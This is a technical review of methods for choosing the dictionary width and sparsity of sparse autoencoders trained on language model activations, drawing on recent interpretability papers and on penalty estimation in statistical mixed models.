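# Choosing Dictionary Size and Sparsity for Sparse Autoencoders by Statistical Model Selection

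## How sparse autoencoders are trained and how their width and sparsity are chosen today

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Training produces a dictionary of many directions, a few of which add up to whatever the larger network represents at a given moment. Researchers must choose the dictionary's width (how many directions it contains) and its sparsity (roughly, how many of them can be active at once). Most choose both by trial, budget or habit. Statistics has older methods for choosing a model's size and penalty strength from the data, but whether they could replace current practice for SAEs is an open question.

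### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is now a standard test model, the vector that passes from layer to layer has d = 768 entries.

A single entry seldom has a clean meaning and may be high on several unrelated topics. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more features than that, some must overlap. A readout of one feature then picks up interference from the features that overlap with it.

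Recovering overlapping features depends on their being sparse and on a nonlinear step. Suppose two non-negative features, f₁ and f₂, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If each is nearly always zero, the two are almost never active together, so the positive part of h gives f₁ and the negative part gives f₂ with very little error. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, as Shi and colleagues note.

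### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the overlap without anyone telling it what the features are. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take the following form as their baseline, for an activation x with d entries and a dictionary of width m:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

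The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the d entries into m numbers, and the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero to give the code z. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction of the dictionary, and the decoder sums these columns, weighted by the code, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one entry of the code together with its decoder column. The word "feature" is better kept for the concept that a latent may or may not capture. L0 is the average number of nonzero code entries per token.

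Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the code's entries times a weight λ, and it drives most entries to zero. Training must also keep the decoder columns at a fixed length. Otherwise the optimiser could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns to match.

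Suppose there is one latent, whose decoder column has length one, and let a be the component of x along that column. Minimising (a − z)² + λz over z ≥ 0 gives z = a − λ/2 when a exceeds λ/2, and zero otherwise. So λ sets the threshold above which the latent is active, and also subtracts λ/2 from every value of a above that threshold. Researchers call this unwanted subtraction shrinkage, and much of the design work since has aimed to remove it.

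Gao and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses L0 directly and the loss is just the reconstruction error. They consider it probably suboptimal to give every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK instead keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens, so the number of latents per token can vary but averages k. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) uses BatchTopK with k = 32.

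JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes the others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, combine it with a penalty on the number of active latents, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$. That count changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient, and they train the thresholds with an approximate one. They also fix λ at 1 and aim for a target L0, so the user still chooses the sparsity.

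As an illustration, not drawn from any particular published run, a TopK SAE could be trained on 500 million tokens of GPT-2 activations with d = 768, using m = 16,384 latents with k = 64 active on each token. The encoder and decoder matrices would each hold about 12.6 million weights. The dictionary would have roughly 21 directions for every dimension of the activation space, and each token would use about 0.4 percent of them. If all latents fired equally often, each would fire on about 1.95 million tokens.

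### Dead latents, splitting and absorption

Some latents stop firing during training and are called dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of their latents died. They also cite a 34-million-latent SAE from another group in which only 12 million latents were alive. To keep latents alive, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a second loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error. With both measures, 7 percent of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million. Anyone who designs a statistical penalty on width has to decide whether to count all m latents or only the live ones.

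In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad one as the dictionary grows. Ahmed and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans, and found broad, less interpretable latents in their smallest dictionaries and more splitting in larger ones. In the dictionary they chose, a single tumour class has several latents, which differ by the side of the brain and by whether the tumour is diffuse or compact. This splitting is useful for studying tumour shape, but someone who wants a tumour detector has to find and combine several latents.

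A sparsity penalty rewards feature absorption, in which a latent fails to fire on some tokens that have the feature it seems to represent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) explains this with two latents, one for tokens that start with S and one for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, both latents should be active on it. But if the decoder column for "short" also contains the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the first latent off and reconstruct the token just as well with one fewer active latent. The "starts with S" latent might then fire on, for example, 95 percent of the words it should and miss an arbitrary 5 percent.

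### How researchers choose the settings

The standard plot in the field shows reconstruction quality against sparsity. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained families of SAEs at different values of λ on three language models. For each SAE, they plotted L0 against the share of the language model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Such curves are useful for comparing designs. The gated SAE, which determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly, needed about half as many active latents as the baseline for comparable fidelity.

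Researchers still have to choose a point on the curve, and a better curve does not necessarily mean better latents. When raters judged latents from both designs blind, the gated ones scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26. This gain in readability is small, and possibly zero, compared with the large gain in efficiency.

For width, the most systematic approach is to fit scaling laws. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted the error as a function of width and k together:

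$$L(m,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \ln m) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

Here L is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_m = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The second term does not involve m, so it is the error that would remain at unlimited width. With m = 16,384 and k = 64, the formula gives L = 0.47. Doubling either m or k alone lowers L to 0.43. The coefficients describe GPT-4, so for GPT-2 these figures are only a guide to the direction of the effect. For any fixed k, the formula's value for L keeps falling as m grows.

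Compute limits the width. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as m to the power 0.6, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times the tokens. If the compute per token also doubles, the total compute roughly triples. A laboratory can use such figures to get the lowest error for its compute budget, but Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People want predictions from a language model but latents from an SAE, and a wider dictionary reaches a lower error partly because it is a looser bottleneck.

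Their other measurements, on GPT-2 small, mostly improved with more latents but changed in different ways as k increased. Raising k made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns. It also made the effects of removing a latent more concentrated, which they count as an improvement. Single latents classified known concepts best at intermediate k. These trends no longer held as k approached 768, where the codes are not usefully sparse.

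Benchmarks test SAEs on more tasks. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on eight evaluations, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 from about 20 to 640. In December 2024 they concluded that no single configuration is best and that merging the scores into one number would hide the trade-offs. In a March 2025 update, they qualified this conclusion for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. These SAEs generally held or improved their scores as width grew, and the team suggested using a large one with an L0 between 50 and 150. This advice is useful, but it covers only one design and leaves a threefold range in L0.

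The same update reports that plain ReLU SAEs, which had shown little absorption in the first round, showed the most of any design after the team improved the training recipe. The team attributes this to the many dead latents in the earlier versions. Dead latents waste width, and they can therefore change a benchmark score in a way that looks like a difference in quality.

Most projects run a small sweep and choose the settings by inspection. He et al. trained SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B at widths of 16,000 and 65,000, using L0 values of 80 and 160 at each width. Ahmed et al. tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the activation and chose 16 to balance reconstruction, readability and the share of dead latents.

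Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) report numbers for a fuller sweep of widths in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They trained SAEs on a network that predicts death in intensive care from 48 hours of patient records. Each latent belongs to particular clinical variables and time windows ("islands"). They varied only the width and scored each SAE on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness measures how much the prediction changes after removing the observations that the SAE marks as important. Plausibility measures how well those observations coincide with signs of organ failure on a standard clinical scale, and a plausibility score of 0.5 is chance level.

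| Width | Dead latents | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.3% | 0.137 | 0.711 |
| 640 | 0.0% | 0.165 | 0.734 |
| 1,280 | 2.0% | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| 2,560 | 23.5% | 0.143 | 0.700 |

Yeo and colleagues chose a width of 1,280, which had the highest plausibility, although faithfulness was highest at 640. The widest of the four dictionaries looks too wide, since almost a quarter of its latents are dead and its plausibility is the lowest. But the evidence for choosing 1,280 over 640 is weak. When the team trained the 1,280 configuration from three random starts for a different comparison, plausibility averaged 0.739 with a standard deviation of 0.013. Using that average reduces the plausibility lead over 640 from 0.022 to 0.005.

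The sparsity sweep is even noisier. It varied how many islands the SAE may use per patient, which is a looser limit than one on latents per token. As the limit doubled repeatedly from 32 to 512, plausibility was 0.713, 0.716, 0.756, 0.714 and 0.763. The drop at 256 means the increase is not monotonic, although Yeo and colleagues describe it that way.

This sweep was also easier to evaluate than most SAE work because the network predicted one outcome and an independent clinical scale identified which observations ought to matter. Nobody has a list of the right features for a language model's general activations, so a sweep there has to rely on proxies, which give conflicting results.

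### Why the training loss cannot choose

Training loss cannot be used to choose an SAE's width or sparsity, because smaller SAEs are nested within larger ones. Adding a latent that never fires to an SAE of width m leaves its reconstruction unchanged, so the best SAE of width m + 1 has a training error at least as low as the best of width m. The same holds for k if the code is the best possible one for each token, because a sum of 65 directions can match any sum of 64 by giving the extra direction a weight of zero. A one-layer encoder only approximates the best code, so for trained SAEs the result for k is a strong tendency. With an L1 penalty, training loss cannot be used to choose λ either, because the value that minimises it is zero.

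Measured curves do not always follow the expected trend. Rajamanoharan et al. found sites where fidelity did not rise steadily with L0, which they attributed to training difficulties. He et al. found one attention layer where the SAEs of width 65,000 explained unusually little variance. Both results look like optimisation failures, so neither is good evidence of a correct width.

Minimizing the loss with no limit on width can lead to a useless dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct activations perfectly by placing a latent at practically every point of the space. Each activation would then have its own latent, and the dictionary would reveal nothing about how the activations are structured.

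The data are N unlabelled activations (500 million in the GPT-2 example), and the analyst must choose a width m and a sparsity, either k or λ. A wrong L0 can give wrong latents, and a new random start can give different ones. The minimum training error E(m, k) never rises as m or k increases, so minimising it always selects the largest values considered. A usable rule must therefore balance fit against a penalty for complexity, and something other than the analyst's preference must determine the size of that penalty.

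## What a correct width or sparsity would be

A width or sparsity can only be correct for some purpose. A rule for selecting them from data might be meant for recovery, which is finding the features the larger network builds its activations from, if such a set exists. It might instead be meant for prediction, which is doing well on activations outside the training data, or for description, which is finding a dictionary that gives a short or useful account of the activations. The best settings for these purposes can differ even in a very small problem.

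*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Suppose every input has exactly one colour and one shape, and the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction. The six directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activations contain a little noise.

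Recovery then means m = 6 and k = 2. Prediction favours larger values if the analyst measures it in the usual way, as reconstruction error on held-out activations. The encoder receives the activation that it has to reconstruct, so a third active latent can rebuild some of the noise and lower the error further. Description may favour m = 9 and k = 1. Naming any two latents out of six takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits per input, and naming one out of nine takes 3.2. If each decoder column has 768 entries of 16 bits, the three extra columns take up 36,864 bits, which the shorter codes offset after about 50,000 inputs. However, the result also depends on the code, because one that exploits the rule of one colour and one shape needs only 3.2 bits per input with the six-latent dictionary, which then gives the shorter description overall.

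Which dictionary is more useful depends on what the user wants to detect. Detecting blue things takes one latent from the smaller dictionary but three from the larger one, while the larger dictionary is more convenient for detecting blue squares.

With k = 1, which is too small for this example, the six true latents leave about half of each activation's squared length unexplained, while the nine composite latents leave only the noise. An analyst who fixed k at 1 and compared reconstruction errors would therefore reject the true dictionary.

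### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that SAEs learn wrong latents when L0 is above or below it. Most SAE papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction. The main evidence in *Sparse but Wrong* comes from synthetic activations whose true features are known. Each activation is a sum of perpendicular feature directions. Each feature occurs with a set probability and varies in strength, and a correlation matrix controls which features tend to occur together. Most of the SAEs trained in the paper are BatchTopK SAEs, whose average L0 need not be a whole number.

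Their smaller model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present 40 percent of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five features. With L0 = 1.8, they started the SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of f₀, but none of the other three features. When they made the correlations negative, the same four latents picked up a negative amount of f₀.

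The negative case may matter more in practice, because most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a small negative component in the direction of Harry Potter.

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, a random correlation matrix and a true L0 of 11. At L0 = 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At L0 = 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, and the latents for common features were the worst. At L0 = 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. In this experiment, setting L0 too low did more harm than setting it too high.

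They then built an SAE from the true feature directions and set its L0 to 5 as well. On 100,000 generated samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its wrong latents, had an error of 2.73. The wrong dictionary reconstructs this kind of data better than the true one when five latents are active. This isn't ordinary overfitting, since training used 15 million samples for only 50 latents.

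A simpler case shows why. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, have strength one and each occur on 40 percent of tokens. B occurs on 70 percent of the tokens that have A and on 20 percent of the rest. The SAE has a latent for A and no room for B, but it can still approximate B with its constant offset and with A's decoder column. If A's column contains only A, the best constant amount of B is 0.4, and the mean squared error along B's direction is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the offset contains 0.2 of B and A's column adds another 0.5, the error falls to 0.18. In general, the best amount of B to put into A's column is

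$$c = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

This is positive for features that occur together more often than chance, negative for those that occur together less often than chance, and zero for independent ones. The five-feature experiment shows the same pattern. If L0 is only slightly too low, B's latent is missing on fewer tokens, so the pull is weaker but still present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

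This is a serious problem for the standard plot of reconstruction against sparsity. Below L0 = 11, the true dictionary scores worse on the plot than a wrong one, and using held-out data would not change that. A training method that finds the right features could therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. The 50-feature SAE still found the correct features when L0 started at 20 and gradually decreased to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and increased to 11. It therefore seems safer to approach the right value from above.

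### Scores for finding the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the decoder. One score is the average overlap between decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

Here $w_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their columns overlap and the score rises. In the 50-feature model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

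Their decoder-projection score, $s_n^{\text{dec}}$, also uses the activations. The analyst subtracts the decoder's offset from each activation in a batch and projects the result onto every decoder column. The score is the threshold that an average of n projections per token exceed, with n set far above any plausible L0. Most latents have nothing to do with a given token, so their projections should be close to zero. Mixed latents contain parts of the features that are present, which spreads the projections out and raises the score. On language models, n close to half the width worked best.

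They tested the score on SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared it with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a known concept from a few latents, on more than 100 tasks. At layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked just above that point. At layer 12 of Gemma, the score of the BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. The range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggest for large Matryoshka SAEs is also below 200, though it applies to a different design.

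The agreement with probing is encouraging, but both measures are indirect. Probing tests concepts that people chose in advance, which may differ from the features the model uses. Common evaluations can also be too easy to pass. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several of these evaluations.

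The projection score is much better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high. On Gemma's layer 5, the score is almost flat above an L0 of 200 and reaches its minimum in that flat region, so the analyst has to judge by eye where the curve bends. Finding the bend also requires training SAEs at many L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They tested only a few layers and assumed that features are linear directions.

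Low overlap does not prove recovery either. In the example with colours and shapes, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the six true latents and 0.25 for the nine composite ones, so minimising $c_{\text{dec}}$ correctly selects the true ones. But any other six perpendicular directions also score 0, even if each mixes all the colours and shapes.

High overlap is a more dependable warning. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, generated signals from 48 directions in 32 dimensions, with two directions per signal, and gave a standard learning algorithm the correct width and sparsity. In ten runs from random starts, the algorithm missed two directions in four runs and four directions in the other six. For every two directions it missed, it had learned one mixture of both and a duplicate of another direction. So the correct width and sparsity do not guarantee the correct dictionary. Schnass then modified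 the algorithm to prune overlapping or unused directions, add promising new ones and slowly raise the number active per signal. This version recovered the true dictionary from starting dictionaries of various sizes. An algorithm can therefore estimate width and sparsity when the data really do come from a sparse dictionary.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

Gao and colleagues doubted that every token should have the same number of active latents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the fixed k of TopK SAEs as a key drawback. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses a function called sparsemax to determine the number of active latents from each input.

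Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, train a small extra network to predict the number for each activation x:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max}\,\sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x))$$

The function σ maps the network's output to between 0 and 1, and $k_{\max}$ is an upper limit. During most of training, a smooth approximation of TopK lets gradients reach this extra network. In the final phase of training and after training, the SAE rounds $\hat{k}$ and keeps exactly that many of the largest latents. A penalty grows as the average of $\hat{k}$ approaches and exceeds a budget k.

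On image embeddings, $\hat{k}$ was low for single objects against plain backgrounds and high for cluttered scenes and for images with text. When the team obscured part of a complex image, $\hat{k}$ fell, but it fell less with a black rectangle than with blurring or a smooth fill. They suspect the network partly treats the rectangle's sharp edges as information. So $\hat{k}$ seems to follow the complexity of an activation, which isn't quite the same as the number of concepts in it.

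They also compared four designs on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. The table gives the share of variance each SAE explains and its absorption score, where lower is better.

| Design | Variance, k = 20 | Absorption, k = 20 | Variance, k = 80 | Absorption, k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.828 | 0.255 | 0.882 | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.831 | 0.317 | 0.882 | 0.116 |
| SoftSAE | 0.821 | 0.299 | 0.874 | 0.093 |
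| Matryoshka | 0.818 | 0.105 | 0.869 | 0.015 |

SoftSAE has less absorption than TopK at k = 80 but more at k = 20, and it explains slightly less variance at both. Letting the number of active latents vary therefore helps modestly at some settings. Raising k from 20 to 80 reduced absorption more than switching from TopK to SoftSAE did at either k.

In SoftSAE, Stępień and colleagues drop the assumption that every token needs the same number of active features, but the user still sets the average through the budget k. This does not refute the idea of one correct L0, because the true L0 of 11 in the synthetic experiments was also an average over samples with different numbers of features. BatchTopK also lets the number vary.

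A single L0 may not suit every latent. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the projections of BatchTopK SAEs at several values of L0. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but a separate group of large projections had appeared. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs in probing at high L0. If their suspicion is right, the correct sparsity is a set of thresholds, one per latent, that together determine L0.

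### Whether any width is complete and atomic

It is less clear that width has a true value. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They looked for such a set in eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

They test completeness by copying latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the smaller SAE's error falls, the latent added something missing, whereas a rise means it repeats what the smaller SAE already represents. Testing all combinations would take too long, so as a shortcut they count a latent as novel if its decoder column has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure".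 The smallest SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere, and the gap is about half as large for the SAE that has the latent.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four per column. It broke the column for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

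Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic features and that users should try several widths for their task. The evidence for incompleteness is strong for the small dictionaries, but that evidence alone is also consistent with a true width larger than any they trained. The meta-SAE result counts against this possibility, because their 49,152-latent dictionary already contained composites while the error was still falling with width, from 1.21 at 49,152 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

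The meta-SAE result has weaknesses too. The meta-SAE left about 45 percent of the variance in the decoder columns unexplained. A network could also have a real, separate feature for Einstein and place its direction near those for science and Germany because the topics are related. Its decoder column would then decompose in the same way. In addition, all eight GPT-2 SAEs used the same sparsity penalty, and L0 was never above 44. If that L0 was too low, it may be partly responsible for the composites, and a wide SAE with more active latents might have fewer. Settling this would require repeating the meta-SAE test while varying width and L0 together.

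### Features that form curves

Some features form shapes in activation space, called feature manifolds, rather than single directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives the examples of days of the week and months of the year, which form circles, and historical years, which lie along a smooth curve. It is unclear how many latents would be correct for a feature manifold. A few latents can span a circle because it lies in a plane, but an SAE can also place dozens around it, each covering a short arc.

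Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask what this does to a growing dictionary. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves one feature. Training then amounts to dividing m latents among the features so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = m$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature i occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents. If every feature is a single direction, one latent each is enough, and a wider SAE simply finds rarer features. If a feature is a manifold, its loss may keep falling as it receives more latents, and they then compete with latents for rare features.

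Suppose that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. When β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to m. When β is smaller, it grows only as

$$D(m) \propto m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents used most of them on a single very common manifold and found just 3 million features. The reconstruction error would still fall smoothly, so a scaling curve would not reveal the problem.

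Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and at least 10,000 latents could go into one sphere without the loss levelling off. But when the strength of the feature also varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider the thick shell more realistic, so this second result is the best evidence against real SAEs being in this regime.

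Their estimate of α is less reliable. They measured how fast firing frequency falls with rank in two public SAEs for Gemma 2, found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and took these as rough values of α. But in their model frequency falls with the exponent 1 + α, so these measurements seem to imply a negative α, which the model does not allow. The decoder columns are more informative. An SAE that had tiled a manifold would have many close neighbours that are all active. In the Gemma SAEs, few latents had a very close neighbour, and in the SAE where the team examined such latents, the neighbours were dead.

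Even in the favourable case, the number of latents does not equal the number of features. An SAE that levels off at two latents per dimension uses four latents for a circle representing the days of the week, two for each axis of the circle's plane, and none of the four represents Tuesday. The SAE may find the correct plane, but the choice of latents within it is a matter of convention.

### Nested dictionaries

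One response is to stop looking for a single width. A Matryoshka SAE trains the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_j}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m_j$ latents. In the example of colours and shapes, training should encourage an inner dictionary of six latents to learn the three colours and three shapes, provided that two latents can be active at once. The outer latents can represent composites such as "blue square". An analyst can then read the same SAE at a coarse or a fine level.

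The results of Stępień and colleagues support this design. At k = 80, the Matryoshka SAE has an absorption score of 0.015, against 0.116 for BatchTopK, and explains only 1.3 percentage points less of the variance. At k = 20, it also splits features less, with a splitting score of 1.12 against 2.89 for BatchTopK, where a score of 1 means that a single latent captures a concept. These gains are much larger than those from letting k vary.

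Nesting makes the choice of width less critical, but someone still has to set the inner sizes, the total width and the sparsity. Earlier work found that SAEs with too few latents mix correlated features, an effect that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare to the mixing at low L0. The innermost dictionary is narrow by design, so its broad, readable latents may also contain pieces of related features. Nesting doesn't obviously help with manifolds, because a circle is not a hierarchy of directions.

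### Neurons as the dictionary

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether language models need a wider dictionary at all. They studied neurons, the hidden units in a model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Earlier researchers had largely given up on neurons, whose mixed meanings they attributed to superposition.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for its best-known example, the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata blames architectural flaws and weak tools, and reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the argument to current language models and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported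 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

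If these findings hold broadly, an MLP layer already has a usable dictionary, and its width was fixed when the model was designed. In GPT-2 small, that width is 3,072 neurons per layer, far fewer than the 16,384 latents in the earlier example. Every analyst would also get the same dictionary, since there is nothing to train. This is a strong argument against fitting a wide SAE to an MLP layer by default. It applies less directly to the vector that passes from layer to layer, on which many SAEs are trained, because that vector sums contributions from many layers and has no neurons of its own.

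The number of active units remains an open choice. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per token in the selected parts of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by 2.9 percent. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same tolerance to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold. The largest models therefore need many more active neurons per token than the number of active latents typical in an SAE. The exact number depends on the 2.9 percent tolerance, which the analyst chooses, as with k in a TopK SAE.

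## How mixed models set a penalty from the data

Statisticians who fit smooth curves have long estimated the strength of a penalty from the data instead of choosing it by hand. Their problem is simpler than training an SAE, because the analyst fixes the building blocks of the curve in advance and only estimates how much of each to use. Wand and Ormerod (2007), in *On semiparametric regression with O'Sullivan penalised splines*, fit a curve to measurements of strontium isotopes in fossil shells of different ages:

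$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the age of a shell, $y_i$ is its isotope ratio, f is the unknown curve and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance σ². They write f as a weighted sum of 24 B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of cubic pieces that join at points called knots. With 24 free weights, ordinary least squares could follow the noise, so they minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

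The integral measures how sharply the curve bends. At λ = 0 the result is the ordinary least-squares fit, and as λ grows the curve approaches a straight line.

### The penalty as a prior

A change of coordinates splits the curve into a straight line, which the penalty ignores, and a set of wiggly components. Wand and Ormerod scale the wiggly components so that the penalty on their coefficients u is λ‖u‖². Leaving out the straight line for the moment, the analyst minimises ‖y − Zu‖² + λ‖u‖², where Z is the matrix that turns u into values of the curve.

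Now suppose each coefficient is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The joint density of the data and the coefficients is then proportional, for fixed variances, to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - Zu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² gives ‖y − Zu‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖u‖², up to a constant. This is the penalised loss with

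$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

So the penalised estimate is the most probable value of u given the data, and λ is the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance. Both variances can be estimated from the data, so λ can be too. If the wiggly components are large compared with the noise, λ should be small.

Statisticians call the coefficients u random effects, and they call the intercept and slope of the straight line fixed effects. A mixed model contains both. *Restricted Likelihood Ratio Tests for Linearity in Scalar-on-Function Regression* (McLean, Hooker and Ruppert, 2018) uses this form to check whether a relationship is linear, by testing whether the variances of its nonlinear components are zero.

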